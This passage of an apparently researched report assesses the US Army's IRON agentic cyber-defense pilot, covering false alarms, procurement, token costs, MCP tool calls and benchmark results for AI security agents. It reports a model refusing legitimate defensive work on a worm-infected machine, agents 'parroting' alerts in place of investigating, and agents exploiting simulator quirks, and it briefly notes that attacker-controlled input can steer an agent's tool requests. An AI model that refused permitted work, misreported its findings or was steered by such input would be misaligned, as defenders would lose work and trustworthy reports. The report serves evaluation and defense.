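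Stanton suggested using digital twins, which are software copies of real systems, to forecast the effects of agents' actions. IRON could then try a change on the copy first. But the forecast would be reliable only if the copy were accurate, and a network that people have been altering for decades is hard to copy accurately.

### Why false alarms limit automatic action

How often anyone needs the undo function will depend largely on how many false alarms get through. Suppose a network produces one million events a day, 100 of which are real attacks, and its sensors catch 99% of those. That gives 99 true alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that the sensors flag by mistake.

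| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.0001% | about 1 | 99 | 99% |

If IRON isolated a computer after every alarm at a 0.1% false-positive rate, about ten out of eleven isolations would be mistakes. To reach the 99% precision that Microsoft requires for containment, the false-positive rate would have to fall to one in a million. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even perfect detection at the 0.1% rate would raise the share of real alarms only from 9.0% to 9.1%.

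IRON investigates alarms before acting on them, however, and this works as a second filter on about 1,100 alarms instead of a million events. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the true ones, about 50 false alarms and 94 true ones would remain, so 65% would be real, up from 9%. If IRON acted on all of them, about a third of its actions would still be mistakes. To reach 99%, the investigation would have to dismiss all but about one of the 1,000 false alarms.

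It can do that only if it finds new evidence. Analyzing the same sensor's data again, however well, may just repeat the sensor's mistake, so the maintenance calendar and the failed logins matter a great deal in the invented case.

The Army could also set a high threshold and let IRON act on fewer alarms. IRON might then handle the 40 clearest attacks with almost no mistakes, but the other 59 would still wait for an analyst, and IRON's purpose is to shorten that wait. If the Army lowers the threshold to respond faster, IRON will mistakenly disconnect more of the Army's own users.

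If IRON isolated 200 computers a week with 99% precision, about two of them would be harmless. An office can tolerate these errors more easily than a unit in combat can.

The figure also depends on how common attacks are. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, half of the alarms on the network in the table are real, but only 9% would be if it faced 10 attacks a day instead of 100. So the precision that Microsoft measures among its customers may not hold on the Army's network, and a threshold that works at one base may be wrong at another. Microsoft validates new detectors in an "audit mode" before wide release. The Army could similarly have IRON record what it would have done, for analysts to check.

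### Why old and mixed networks are hard to automate

An accurate judgment is of little use if IRON can't reach the right computer or if its command has an unexpected effect. Both problems are more likely on networks as old and mixed as the Army's.

According to ECS, the Army's endpoint suite alone combines tools from Elastic, ThreatQuotient, Forescout, Trellix, Tychon and others, and its second phase, which began in 2022, added Defender. ECS says it has integrated these tools into one system. If so, part of IRON's integration work is already done. But an Army network also includes firewalls, radios and old servers, some of which may have no modern security software.

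A simple order such as "isolate this computer" can therefore require different commands on different equipment. If the computer runs Defender, Defender can cut it off directly. If it doesn't, according to Microsoft, Defender can have the computers it protects block traffic from the suspicious one. The intruder can still reach any machine without Defender.

The translation software in IACD's design was supposed to solve this problem. The project's designers accepted that every organization would bring its own mix of tools and described combining them as a challenge. Translation handles differences between commands, but it doesn't give IRON any information about which of two identical old servers runs the payroll and which runs nothing.

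Even changes ordered from the top are hard to apply consistently. US Cyber Command sets "cyber protection conditions", graded levels of security that military networks must adopt. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (2025), whose authors include researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the way networks carry out these orders as "largely manual, inconsistent, and error-prone". It presents a prototype built to automate the work. The prototype is meant to apply changes that people have already chosen, whereas IRON would also have to choose the changes.

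In November 2026, Stanton argued that the military must make its networks more alike. He said it will fall behind attackers who use AI unless it automates configuration changes and uses agents for defense. But it can't automate those changes, he said, unless it makes its networks less complex. Harper reported that Stanton asked his audience to imagine automating a change on their current networks and warned of "second- and third-order effects".

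If a hundred bases had the same setup, engineers could test a change once and expect similar results everywhere, but if every setup were different, they would need far more tests, or IRON would have to act without them. Stanton also blames neglect. He said in September that the military has postponed maintaining its networks for three decades because it didn't treat them as weapon systems like tanks and aircraft.

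But standardizing the Army's networks would probably take years, and the Army wants IRON much sooner. In the meantime, it could limit automatic action to equipment it understands well, such as ordinary office workstations, and leave the rest to people. Standardization also adds risk, since a bad command that breaks one network could break all of them.

Segmentation could limit that damage. Stanton described a design in which a corps commander can take risks with data inside the corps' area, while a security checkpoint keeps those risks out of SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. He was talking about data sharing, but similar boundaries might keep an agent's mistake from spreading.

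Operating such a network also takes skilled people, and Stanton called the work "non-trivial". In September he said that people may not release an agent on a network he is responsible for unless they understand what it is doing. His command defends the Pentagon's networks, so his standard could affect how much freedom IRON gets.

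## What did the Army buy, and what would wider use cost?

The Army bought a trial of IRON from two companies for $2.6 million. That wouldn't pay for defending the whole Army network, but the way it ran the purchase could let the Army give the same companies a much larger contract without another competition. Token charges could also grow far beyond the price of the trial.

### From over 100 submissions to two winners

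The Army asked for proposals through a Call for Solutions under the Army Open Solicitation, Intelligence Community News reported. The Army first released the Open Solicitation, a standing invitation to companies, in May 2025. *Army Open Solicitation* (Lynch, 2025) describes two ways for companies to respond. They can offer ideas at any time in areas where the Army lacks a capability, or answer a Call for Solutions, which describes a particular problem and has a deadline.

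Project Griffin gave companies only about a week, until August 27, to submit solution briefs, short papers describing what they would build. Pugh had said he didn't want the call to stay open for months, AFCEA reported.

The selection had three phases, and companies pitched their ideas to the Army in the second. Army Contracting Command described a similar process in another call, *Enterprise-wide OT/ICS/FRCS Modernization and Integration Prototype 1.0*, for work on industrial control systems. Companies first submit a brief of up to 20 pages. The best two or three then plan repairs for two sample sites, and the highest-rated company negotiates a price and terms. The schedule allows 40 days for the whole process. Project Griffin's phases may have differed in the details.

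The Army cut the field to ten companies before it picked two, Pugh said in October, according to Lawrence. In the August solicitation, the Army had reserved the right to limit the pitches to seven companies. The two numbers could both be correct if the Army didn't use that limit, or if ten companies passed the first reading and only some of them pitched.

Either way, fewer than 2% of the submissions won. The competition was unusually large for the Open Solicitation. According to Lynch, the solicitation's always-open route had attracted 53 submissions by December 2025. A call for a small attack drone had drawn 27 companies.

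The Army named the winners about two months after the deadline, while high-value Army contracts "routinely exceed one year in award time", according to a call for AI contracting tools that BidNet Direct (2025) reproduced. Part of the difference is due to size, since a $2.6 million trial needs less review than a contract worth hundreds of millions.

### Did AWS have a head start?

AWS was at AI TTX 2.0, the April exercise that led to Project Griffin, and six months later it won part of the work. That could look like favoritism, but there is little evidence for it. Thirteen other companies attended the same exercise, including AWS's main cloud rivals, Microsoft and Google. The call was open to companies that hadn't attended, and WWT, the other winner, isn't among the twelve participants that Axios named. (WWT could be one of the two that asked to stay anonymous.)

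Attending probably helped a little. Companies had only about a week to write a brief, and those that had spent half a day in April discussing the problem with the Army's cyber leaders knew more about what the leaders wanted. But AWS shared this advantage with the other participants, and any large contractor already working with the Army would have had a similar one.

### How the purchase differs from an ordinary contract

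In the past, the Army often set firm requirements and paid a company to build a system from scratch, covering its costs plus a fee. This could take years, and the result didn't always suit the soldiers who received it. Project Griffin used a newer method called a commercial solutions opening, in which the Army describes a problem and asks companies what they already have that might solve it. Nesaw (2025), in *CPE-IEW&S Kicks Off First CSO Solicitation Focused on Electromagnetic Warfare*, explains how the organization now buying IRON uses the method. After selecting a company, the Army works out the scope, schedule and terms with it.

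The process ends in one of two kinds of agreement. One is a contract for commercial products under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchases. The other is an "other transaction agreement" (OTA), which falls outside the FAR and lets officials and companies negotiate most terms from scratch. Harper's report on the award doesn't specify which kind Project Griffin uses. Linenberger's word "prototype" fits an OTA, but people also use the term loosely.

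OTAs are no longer unusual. The Pentagon committed over $18 billion through them in fiscal 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made them the default for projects using the Pentagon's special process for buying software.

OTAs can attract companies that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon's paperwork, but they also give the government less information about what a company's work costs. By law, an OTA worth more than $5 million must normally include a clause that lets GAO examine the company's records. Project Griffin is too small for this requirement to apply.

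### How a prototype can become a large contract

If Project Griffin uses an OTA, the Army may be able to buy the full system without another competition. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* lets the Pentagon give a follow-on production contract directly to the companies that built a prototype, if it chose them competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. "Production" includes manufacturing, maintaining software and expanding its use.

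The Army chose two from over 100 submissions, which would probably meet the condition about competition. Success is harder to judge, because the law doesn't define how well a prototype must work. If the Army and the companies agreed on a loose standard, such as connecting an agent to three security tools, IRON could pass without showing that it can tell attacks from false alarms.

A Pentagon rule, *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, allows the follow-on to be a standard contract only if both the original solicitation and the agreement provided for one. For a follow-on worth more than $100 million, a senior official must also declare in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and notify Congress.

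The sums can grow large. Microsoft modified its augmented-reality headset for soldiers, and the Army gave the company a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. GAO reports that hardware and software problems delayed the headset, and that the Army later shrank the program and planned to hold a new competition.

Many prototypes may never get that far. The Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype OTAs in fiscal 2024 and $2 billion to production OTAs, but it didn't systematically track the standard contracts that grew out of prototypes, so GAO couldn't calculate a success rate. Ten of the 18 weapon programs GAO examined planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to see the companies' costs more clearly and avoid overpaying. The Army could do the same with IRON.

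The Army could also protect itself by owning the connections between the agents and the security tools. The call for industrial control systems requires broad government rights to all newly written code and interfaces, so that the Army can copy and change them. If Project Griffin's agreements include similar rights, the Army could keep WWT's connectors and replace the agents. Otherwise, it might have to pay for the same connectors again whenever it changed suppliers.

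### What AWS, WWT and Crogl bring

WWT's contribution is the clearer of the two, since Harper quotes Linenberger on the integrations it is delivering with Crogl. Crogl is a startup with $30 million in funding, and its software sorts, investigates and documents security alerts, according to MSSP Alert's *Crogl offers MSSPs a free version of its agentic AI-powered security platform*. Crogl's listing on AWS's online marketplace says the software can search a customer's security records without first converting them to a common format. This would be useful on a network as mixed as the Army's. The software also produces a record of each investigation that the customer can give to an auditor. Crogl's support package covers connections to tools such as Splunk, which collects and searches logs, and ServiceNow, which manages tickets.

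These descriptions come from Crogl's own marketing, and they focus on investigating alerts, whereas IRON must also act on them. Crogl says its technology is meant to help analysts, not replace them. That doesn't rule out automatic responses, but the part of IRON that decides when to disconnect a computer may have to come from somewhere else.

It could come from AWS, but Harper's article doesn't describe the company's part in the project. AWS rents out computers and AI models, so it would be a natural supplier of those the agents run on. AWS's *Army R&D team uses agentic engineering to build secure, compliant code* also promotes a system that lets AI agents help an Army research team write software. Neither fact shows what AWS will build for Project Griffin.

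The companies could be building two parts of one system or two separate prototypes. Sok said in August that Project Griffin would include multiple solutions that together make up the defensive response, which suggests parts of one system. Crogl's software can run on AWS's cloud, so the two companies' products could work together. But the Army made two awards, and separate prototypes would let it compare the companies before buying more.

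Harper gives the combined value but not each company's share, which AI models they will use or how long the pilot will last. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, $2.6 million would pay for about ten engineers for a year, with nothing left for computing. That might be enough to connect existing products to a few tools and test them on part of the network, but it would not be enough to develop a new AI model.

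The choice of model affects both security and cost. Crogl lets each customer choose and host its own model, including on networks with no outside connection. AWS offers models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon began looking for alternatives to Claude after Anthropic resisted requests to relax limits on its use, according to crypto.news' *Pentagon signs Nvidia, Microsoft, AWS for classified AI programs*. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but it is unclear whether this limits the models AWS may use for Project Griffin.

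### How an agent uses a security tool through MCP

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to turn that text into a command, such as one to isolate a computer. MCP standardizes how that software communicates with outside tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, but it also works with other companies' models.

Suppose an agent is investigating the supply-office workstation from the earlier example, and an engineer has written a small program, called an MCP server, that connects to Microsoft Defender. When the agent's software starts, it requests a list of the server's functions, such as "find device" and "isolate device". The list includes a short description of each function and the information it needs. Isolating a device might require the device's ID and a reason.

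The agent's software adds this list to the model's input. To isolate the workstation, the model outputs a structured request with the function's name, the workstation's ID and the reason. The agent's software can check whether this agent may isolate workstations and whether its confidence is above the threshold. If both conditions are met, the software sends the request to the MCP server, which translates it into the command that Defender's API expects. Defender isolates the workstation and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

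The check in the middle matters most for safety. It can be ordinary code with fixed rules that block a mistaken request from the model, such as one to disconnect a server. MCP doesn't supply these rules, so someone has to write them for each network. MCP also has security weaknesses, because an attacker who can change the model's input may be able to influence its requests.

MCP's main advantage is that it saves engineers work. If five kinds of agent each needed a custom connection to each of 20 security tools, engineers would build 100 connections. With MCP as a shared standard, they can build one server for each tool and add MCP support to each kind of agent, which is 25 pieces of work. The Army could also replace an agent without rebuilding the servers. A direct API connection may still be better for a simple step that never changes, such as opening a ticket, because it doesn't need a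 model to choose the function.

The lists of functions also cost money. If an agent has access to 100 functions and each description takes 200 tokens, the model has to read 20,000 tokens before it reaches the alert. It may have to read them again at every step, though providers usually charge less for repeated tokens. Giving each agent only the functions it needs makes it cheaper to run and limits the harm it can do.

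### What 10,000 investigations a day would cost

Sok warned companies about this kind of expense in August. According to Lawrence, Sok said the Army would have a problem with a pilot that looked great but led to an "inflated cost at the end". Sok asked the companies how the Army could keep token costs down.

The Army hasn't published how many alerts IRON would investigate or how many tokens it would use, so the figures here are assumptions. If an investigation takes 50,000 tokens and the model costs $3 per million tokens, each investigation costs 15 cents. At 10,000 investigations a day, the Army would pay $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year. At a million a day, it would pay about $55 million a year, and the pilot's $2.6 million would last about 17 days.

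Whether this is expensive depends on what the agent replaces. If an analyst costs $60 an hour and spends half an hour on each alert, that comes to $30 per alert, or 200 times as much as the agent. Investigating 10,000 alerts a day at that speed would take 625 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Token costs are therefore minor for alerts that people would otherwise read, but they become a problem when the Army uses agents to investigate huge numbers of alerts that nobody would have opened.

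Taking more steps can also raise an agent's cost sharply. The ten-step investigation from the start of the report takes 110,000 tokens. Twenty steps would take 420,000, nearly four times as many. An agent that performs well in a short demonstration might therefore cost several times more on difficult cases.

Discounts for rereading greatly reduce the cost. Suppose a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already read. In the ten-step case, only 20,000 of the 110,000 tokens are new, so the cost falls from 33 cents to about 9 cents.

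How the Army pays will influence how the companies design the system. If they earn money on every token, they have little reason to make the agents use fewer tokens. A fixed annual price would give them that reason, but they would also save money by investigating less thoroughly. The Army could reduce this risk by testing how many attacks the agents miss.

### Cheaper filters and smaller models

The Army doesn't need its most capable model to examine every alert. Suppose it receives a million alerts a day and simple rules, which use no tokens, can close 90% of them, such as duplicates and alerts that match scheduled maintenance. A small model that costs 30 cents per million tokens then reads 5,000 tokens about each of the remaining 100,000 alerts, which costs $150 a day. If it forwards a tenth of them, the full agent investigates 10,000 alerts a day.

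| Arrangement | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent investigates 10,000 alerts a day | $1,500 | about $550,000 |
| Full agent investigates 1 million alerts a day | $150,000 | about $55 million |
| Rules and a small model screen 1 million alerts, and the full agent investigates 10,000 | $1,650 | about $600,000 |

The filters reduce the bill by 99%, but each one can also discard real attacks. If 100 of the million alerts are real and each filter passes on 95% of the real ones it receives, only about 90 reach the full agent. Improving the full agent would not help catch the other ten, because it never receives them.

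The Army could look for these mistakes by sending a random 1% of the dismissed alerts to the full agent. This would add about 9,900 investigations a day and raise the yearly bill to about $1.1 million, still a small fraction of $55 million. But with ten attacks missed each day, the sample would catch only about one every ten days. It would show the Army how often its filters miss attacks, but it wouldn't stop most of them.

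### Will falling prices solve the problem?

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the Army's costs fell at the same rate, the $55 million bill would drop to about $4.2 million after one year and about $320,000 after two.

The Army's costs would probably fall more slowly than Epoch's estimate, which is for a fixed level of performance. To benefit from falling prices, the Army would have to keep switching to newer, cheaper models and test the agents again each time, because a confidence threshold that suits one model may not suit the next. Attackers will also get better models, so a level of performance that was good enough last year may no longer be. And as tokens get cheaper, the Army may be tempted to use more of them on longer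 investigations.

If the Army runs a model on its own computers, it pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. That hardware has to be able to handle the busiest hour, not just the average one. Ten thousand investigations spread evenly over a day would need about 5,800 tokens a second. If they all came within two hours, during the kind of attack the Army imagined in April, the system would have to process about 69,000 tokens a second or let alerts wait. The extra machines would sit idle on most days. Renting capacity from a cloud company avoids this waste, but the Army could then handle a surge only if the company had enough capacity to spare during a crisis and the network connection still worked.

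For wider use, the Army would have to pay not only for tokens and hardware but also for software licenses, connections to more security tools, and people to maintain the system and check its decisions. The call for industrial control systems requires companies to estimate the government's total cost over five years, including licenses, hardware and maintenance. If Project Griffin's call did the same, the Army already has estimates from AWS and WWT to compare with the pilot's actual running costs.

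## How well do AI agents investigate and stop intrusions?

Project Griffin has no public results yet, so the best evidence comes from tests of similar systems. AI agents can investigate alerts fairly well if their designers organize the work carefully. They are worse at finding and removing every trace of an intrusion. Researchers have tested automatic response mostly on simulated networks. Agents have made the clearest progress at finding and fixing flaws in source code, but IRON probably won't do much of that.

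Most of these tests used AI models that newer ones have since overtaken, so today's agents would probably score higher.

### Investigating an alert

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), an early test by researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, measured whether AI models could understand the evidence that analysts work with. The researchers ran malicious programs in a sandbox and wrote 609 multiple-choice questions about the resulting logs. A model got credit only if it chose every correct option and no wrong ones. Models answered 23–34% of the questions correctly. They did better on questions about threat intelligence reports, which describe attackers and their methods, answering 43–53% correctly when they read the reports as images and 5 to 10 percentage points more when they read them as text.

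These models only had to read what they received, whereas an investigator also has to decide what to look for. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests this with eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, each based on a real attack. An agent starts with one alert and searches 57 tables of logs for a connected fact, such as which account the attacker used. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it includes the last clue before the correct answer, 0.16 for the clue before that, and so on.

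The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606 on 589 questions. Because answers can earn partial credit, it answered at most 61% of them correctly. Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o averaged only 0.293, and Microsoft (2025) reported 56.2% for GPT-5 in October. Microsoft has since released a follow-up, CTI-REALM, which tests whether agents can write rules for detecting attacks.

IRON's first job is to decide whether an alert comes from a real attack. The closest test of this is ALERT-BENCH, by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (a SOC is a security operations center, where analysts handle alerts). They replayed four days of recorded network activity through a monitoring system and took 1,247 of the alerts it raised, 225 of which came from an attack. For each alert, an agent could search the surrounding records through MCP, then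 had to dismiss the alert or send it to an analyst.

The researchers tried five common ways of organizing an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest design read the alert, made up to three searches and decided. It missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the other four designs missed more. The design that used the most tokens, over six times as many as the simplest, missed 70.2%.

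The agents dismissed real attacks partly because they took an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong, when it may only have meant that they had looked in the wrong place. The simplest design dismissed 80% of the real attacks when its searches found no records, compared with 28% when at least one search found something. Asking a model to review its own decision didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into mistakes.

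Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision. Another looks for flaws in that decision without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. The third agent needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to send it to an analyst. With the same AI model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent analysts about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless ones.

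That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than its size suggests. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web-server errors, which produced none of the harmless alerts. A script that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. No one could have known this beforehand, and on another network ordinary users would cause such errors too. Still, AIDA's score shows little about subtler attacks; for example, only two of the alerts involved an intruder gaining higher privileges on a computer.

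Even AIDA's error rates would be too high for fully automatic action. On the earlier example network, with about 1,000 false alarms and 99 true ones a day, about one in nine of the computers that IRON isolated would be harmless.

An agent can also reach the right decision without investigating. *SIR-Bench* (2026) calls one version of this "alert parroting", in which an agent restates the alert without finding anything new. For example, an agent might respond to an alert about a suspicious login from abroad by confidently explaining that such logins are suspicious. An analyst reading the ticket might think two sources agree, when the alert is the only source. SIR-Bench has 794 cases based on 129 patterns from real incidents, and its scoring assumes that nothing happened unless the agent finds concrete evidence beyond the alert. The Army could score IRON's tickets the same way.

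### Finding the rest of the intrusion

Agents do much worse without an alert to start from. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records and asked them to flag every malicious event, with no hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To meet the researchers' minimum for unsupervised use, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attacker tactic, and none did. This is a strict measure, because an agent that understood the attack but flagged only a few of its events would score badly.

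This failure matters less for IRON's first decision, which starts from an alert, than for the work that follows, because an intruder usually does many things that raise no alert.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this later stage. The researchers broke into ten cloud computers using real attack methods, and only 30–40% of the attackers' actions could trigger alerts. They then gave 23 AI models a copy of each computer's disk, the alerts and the security scan results. The models had to report what had happened and write a plan to repair the damage.

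Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs. Every model scored higher for finding problems than for planning repairs, and GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, with 70.7% and 36.0%. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten computers.

The models were still far better than a conventional security scan at finding the hidden ways back in that attackers leave, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls their program. The models scored between 38% and 79%, and the scan scored 2.1%.

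Most of the repair plans began with good steps but omitted later ones. A model might recommend stopping the malicious program and deleting its file, but omit replacing stolen passwords or checking that the computer's normal services still worked. On an Army network, IRON could isolate the right computer and mark the ticket as resolved while the intruder logged in somewhere else with a stolen password.

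On every attempt, Opus 4.7 also refused to investigate one of the ten computers, which a self-spreading worm had infected. Its scores are therefore averages for the other nine. Safety refusals are meant to stop people from misusing a model, but these blocked legitimate defensive work. If IRON's model did this during an attack, someone would have to notice quickly and take over the case.

These scores have two weaknesses. Three AI models, including Opus 4.7, did the grading. They also graded written plans, so the scores don't show whether an agent could carry out the repairs without breaking something.

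### Responding on simulated networks

Researchers have studied automatic response for years, mostly with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions in a simulated network, gains or loses points based on the results, and learns which actions work. These programs usually aren't language models, so their scores don't predict how well IRON will perform, but they do show how hard it is to measure a defender fairly.

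The best-known tests are the CAGE Challenges, a series of competitions on a simulated network. In the fourth, CAGE 4, a team of agents defends the network and its simulated users against a scripted attacker. The team loses points when users can't do their work or reach a service, and when the attacker causes damage. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, report that a team that does nothing loses about 6,593 points per episode. KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers most often compare theirs with, lose about 191 and 131.

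KEEP gets these strong results by wiping and restoring computers about 77 times per episode. Rice and colleagues found that the attacker was on the computer in only 45.6% of these cases, so KEEP wiped a clean computer about 42 times per episode. This was still much better than choosing at random, since the attacker was on about 19% of the defended computers at any given moment.

CAGE 4 deducts one point for each restoration, plus points for whatever the users lose while the computer is down. Those penalties may not reflect how much such disruptions matter to the Army, since an office can tolerate an interruption more easily than a unit in combat can. A defender trained on the wrong penalties will make bad tradeoffs, even if it gets an excellent score.

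The scores also depend on the attacker. Rice and colleagues changed the scripted attacker so that it took control of computers faster and spent more of its time causing damage. Both defenders then lost about six times as many points. Some of the increase would have happened with any defender, because this attacker was more destructive. But a defender's score against one scripted attacker is a poor predictor of how it would do against others.

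KEEP's choices are partly random, and its average score over the same 100 episodes varied by up to 14.9 points between runs. First and second place on the competition's leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart, so their order may have been due to chance.

Rice and colleagues know of no deployed defender that learned to respond through reinforcement learning. Companies do automate responses on real networks, as in the QNET incident, but usually with fixed rules or narrower detection systems.

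### What a simulation leaves out

Without simulated users, an agent may learn to protect the network by badly disrupting normal traffic, according to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026). The extreme version of this strategy is to disconnect every computer, which is the easiest way to stop every attack.

Simulated users only partly solve the problem. They can open files and send email on schedule, but they don't face deadlines or find workarounds when their computers stop working. If IRON keeps isolating a soldier's laptop, the soldier might start using a personal phone, which would make the network less secure. A simulator will show this behavior only if its designers anticipated it.

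A simulator may also have quirks that an agent can exploit. If simulated attackers always wait three steps before moving to another computer, for example, the agent may learn to rely on the delay. It would then score well in the simulator but fail against a real attacker who didn't wait.

Researchers have therefore started to use cyber ranges, which are test networks that run real software. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned in a simulator and then defended a range. It reports that most earlier projects had tested their agents only in simulation. In *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), the defender learns directly on an emulated company network with real software, real security flaws and simulated users. The paper calls this an "operational network" but makes clear that it has no real users or attackers. The Army should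 check what vendors mean by similar phrases in sales material.

*BlueSTAR* (2026) describes the design most similar to IRON. Fixed rules deal with obvious threats within a set time, and a language model handles cases that require evidence from several computers. On test networks that included industrial equipment, the language model contained attacks that the rules alone could not, without making the system worse at stopping those the rules already handled. *BlueSTAR* also measured the harm that the defense itself caused, giving more weight to the most important parts of the network.

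This is encouraging for the Army because it suggests a language model can add something useful to fixed rules. But BlueSTAR first needed other software to extract the signs of an attack from the raw logs, which were too large and noisy for the model. If IRON needs the same step, its performance will depend partly on how well data from many different sensors is prepared.

*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) argued that, as of March 2026, nobody had built a good test of a full incident response in which AI agents do all the work and people only supervise. It said that existing benchmarks covered separate tasks, and that combining them would not test the full response.

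### Finding and fixing software flaws

The largest public test of automatic patching was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, searching real open-source programs for 63 flaws that the organizers had planted.

Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. They also discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. The teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. (Some early reports give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.)

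DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but a task could be proving that a flaw existed, checking someone else's report or grouping related findings, as well as fixing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw the systems patched, although the money also paid for all their other work. That is over 50 times the per-task figure, though it may still be cheap for a serious flaw.

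Some patches that passed automatic tests were wrong. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom were on the winning team, had experts review patches by hand. Two general patching agents were given proof of each flaw, and 38–46% of their patches that passed the automatic tests had mistakes. Even two of the more accurate competition systems submitted wrong patches 16–21% of the time. For example, if a flaw made a program repeat a step forever, an agent might limit the number of repetitions instead of fixing the cause. The program would no longer freeze, but it might stop before finishing legitimate work.

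Reliability affected the ranking more than skill did. Three of the seven systems had severe stability problems during the final. Two of them probably had trouble with a program whose test files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a reliable system using fairly basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

AI systems have improved since then, especially at finding flaws. DARPA offered the finalists bonus prizes for working on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reports that Microsoft's system scored 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can trigger flaws in real software projects. The score counts any crash the system causes, so it doesn't measure whether the system can repair the flaws it finds.

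The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge wrote new code, while the patching in IRON's requirements probably means installing patches that software companies have already written and tested. The difficult questions will then be whether a computer can restart now and whether the patch will break an old program that a unit depends on, neither of which the competition tested.

### The Army's own evidence

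The Army has released much less evidence than these researchers. In its most striking claim, Eubank said in October 2026 that an AI agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

That is about 90 times as fast in calendar time, but people work about 40 hours a week, and an agent can run all night. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours and two full days is 48, so the agent would be about 22 times as fast per hour. The difference would be smaller if the officer had other duties or spent weeks waiting for access to data.

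Ceder's report doesn't specify the task, which matters more than the exact ratio. Software can easily beat a person at sorting ten million log entries, but working out how an unknown intruder got into the network would be much more impressive. The job title suggests the task was data analysis, and an agent that finishes a long analysis quickly may not be good at deciding within a minute whether to disconnect a server.

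The quality of the work also matters, since the agent might have made mistakes the officer would have avoided or found things the officer missed. Someone also has to check the result, and Eubank said all of the agents' work currently has a human in the loop. If checking took a month, the job would take 32 days instead of two, and the agent would be less than six times as fast as the officer in calendar time. The time people spent setting up the agent and fixing failed attempts should count too.

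One comparison in a speech isn't enough to plan a workforce around, but the Army could test the claim with a fairly small experiment. It could give the same 20 tasks to several officers and several agents, have experts grade the results without knowing who produced them, and compare the total hours of human work, including setup and checking. The agents might well do much better than the officers, since Eubank has watched them work and may have good reasons for his enthusiasm.

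The evidence for Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI tool for detecting threats, has a similar problem, because Pugh praised the tool without giving figures. The praise may be deserved, but judging the tool requires its false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate, since a tool that flagged every login as suspicious would catch every login made with a stolen password.

The Army could test Panoptic Junction by having a red team carry out 50 intrusions without warning the tool's operators. It would count how many intrusions the tool caught, how long it took to catch them and how many false alarms it raised during the test, then compare those numbers with what the Army's ordinary sensors caught. False alarms will matter even more if Panoptic Junction starts to act on the threats it finds, as Pugh wants.

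### What these results mean for IRON

Some of the mistakes in these tests would be more dangerous on an Army network. On ALERT-BENCH, the agents all searched one complete set of records and treated empty results as a sign of safety. On an old and mixed network, a search may return nothing because a server keeps no logs or a sensor has failed. An agent that treats those results as a sign of safety would dismiss the most attacks in the parts of the network that the Army monitors least. IRON should record whether the logs it searched were complete and send the alert to a person if they weren't.

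The results also support keeping a case open after IRON isolates a computer, until an analyst has checked for stolen passwords and other infected machines. Agents are bad at finishing the cleanup, even though they are good at noticing the obvious problem.

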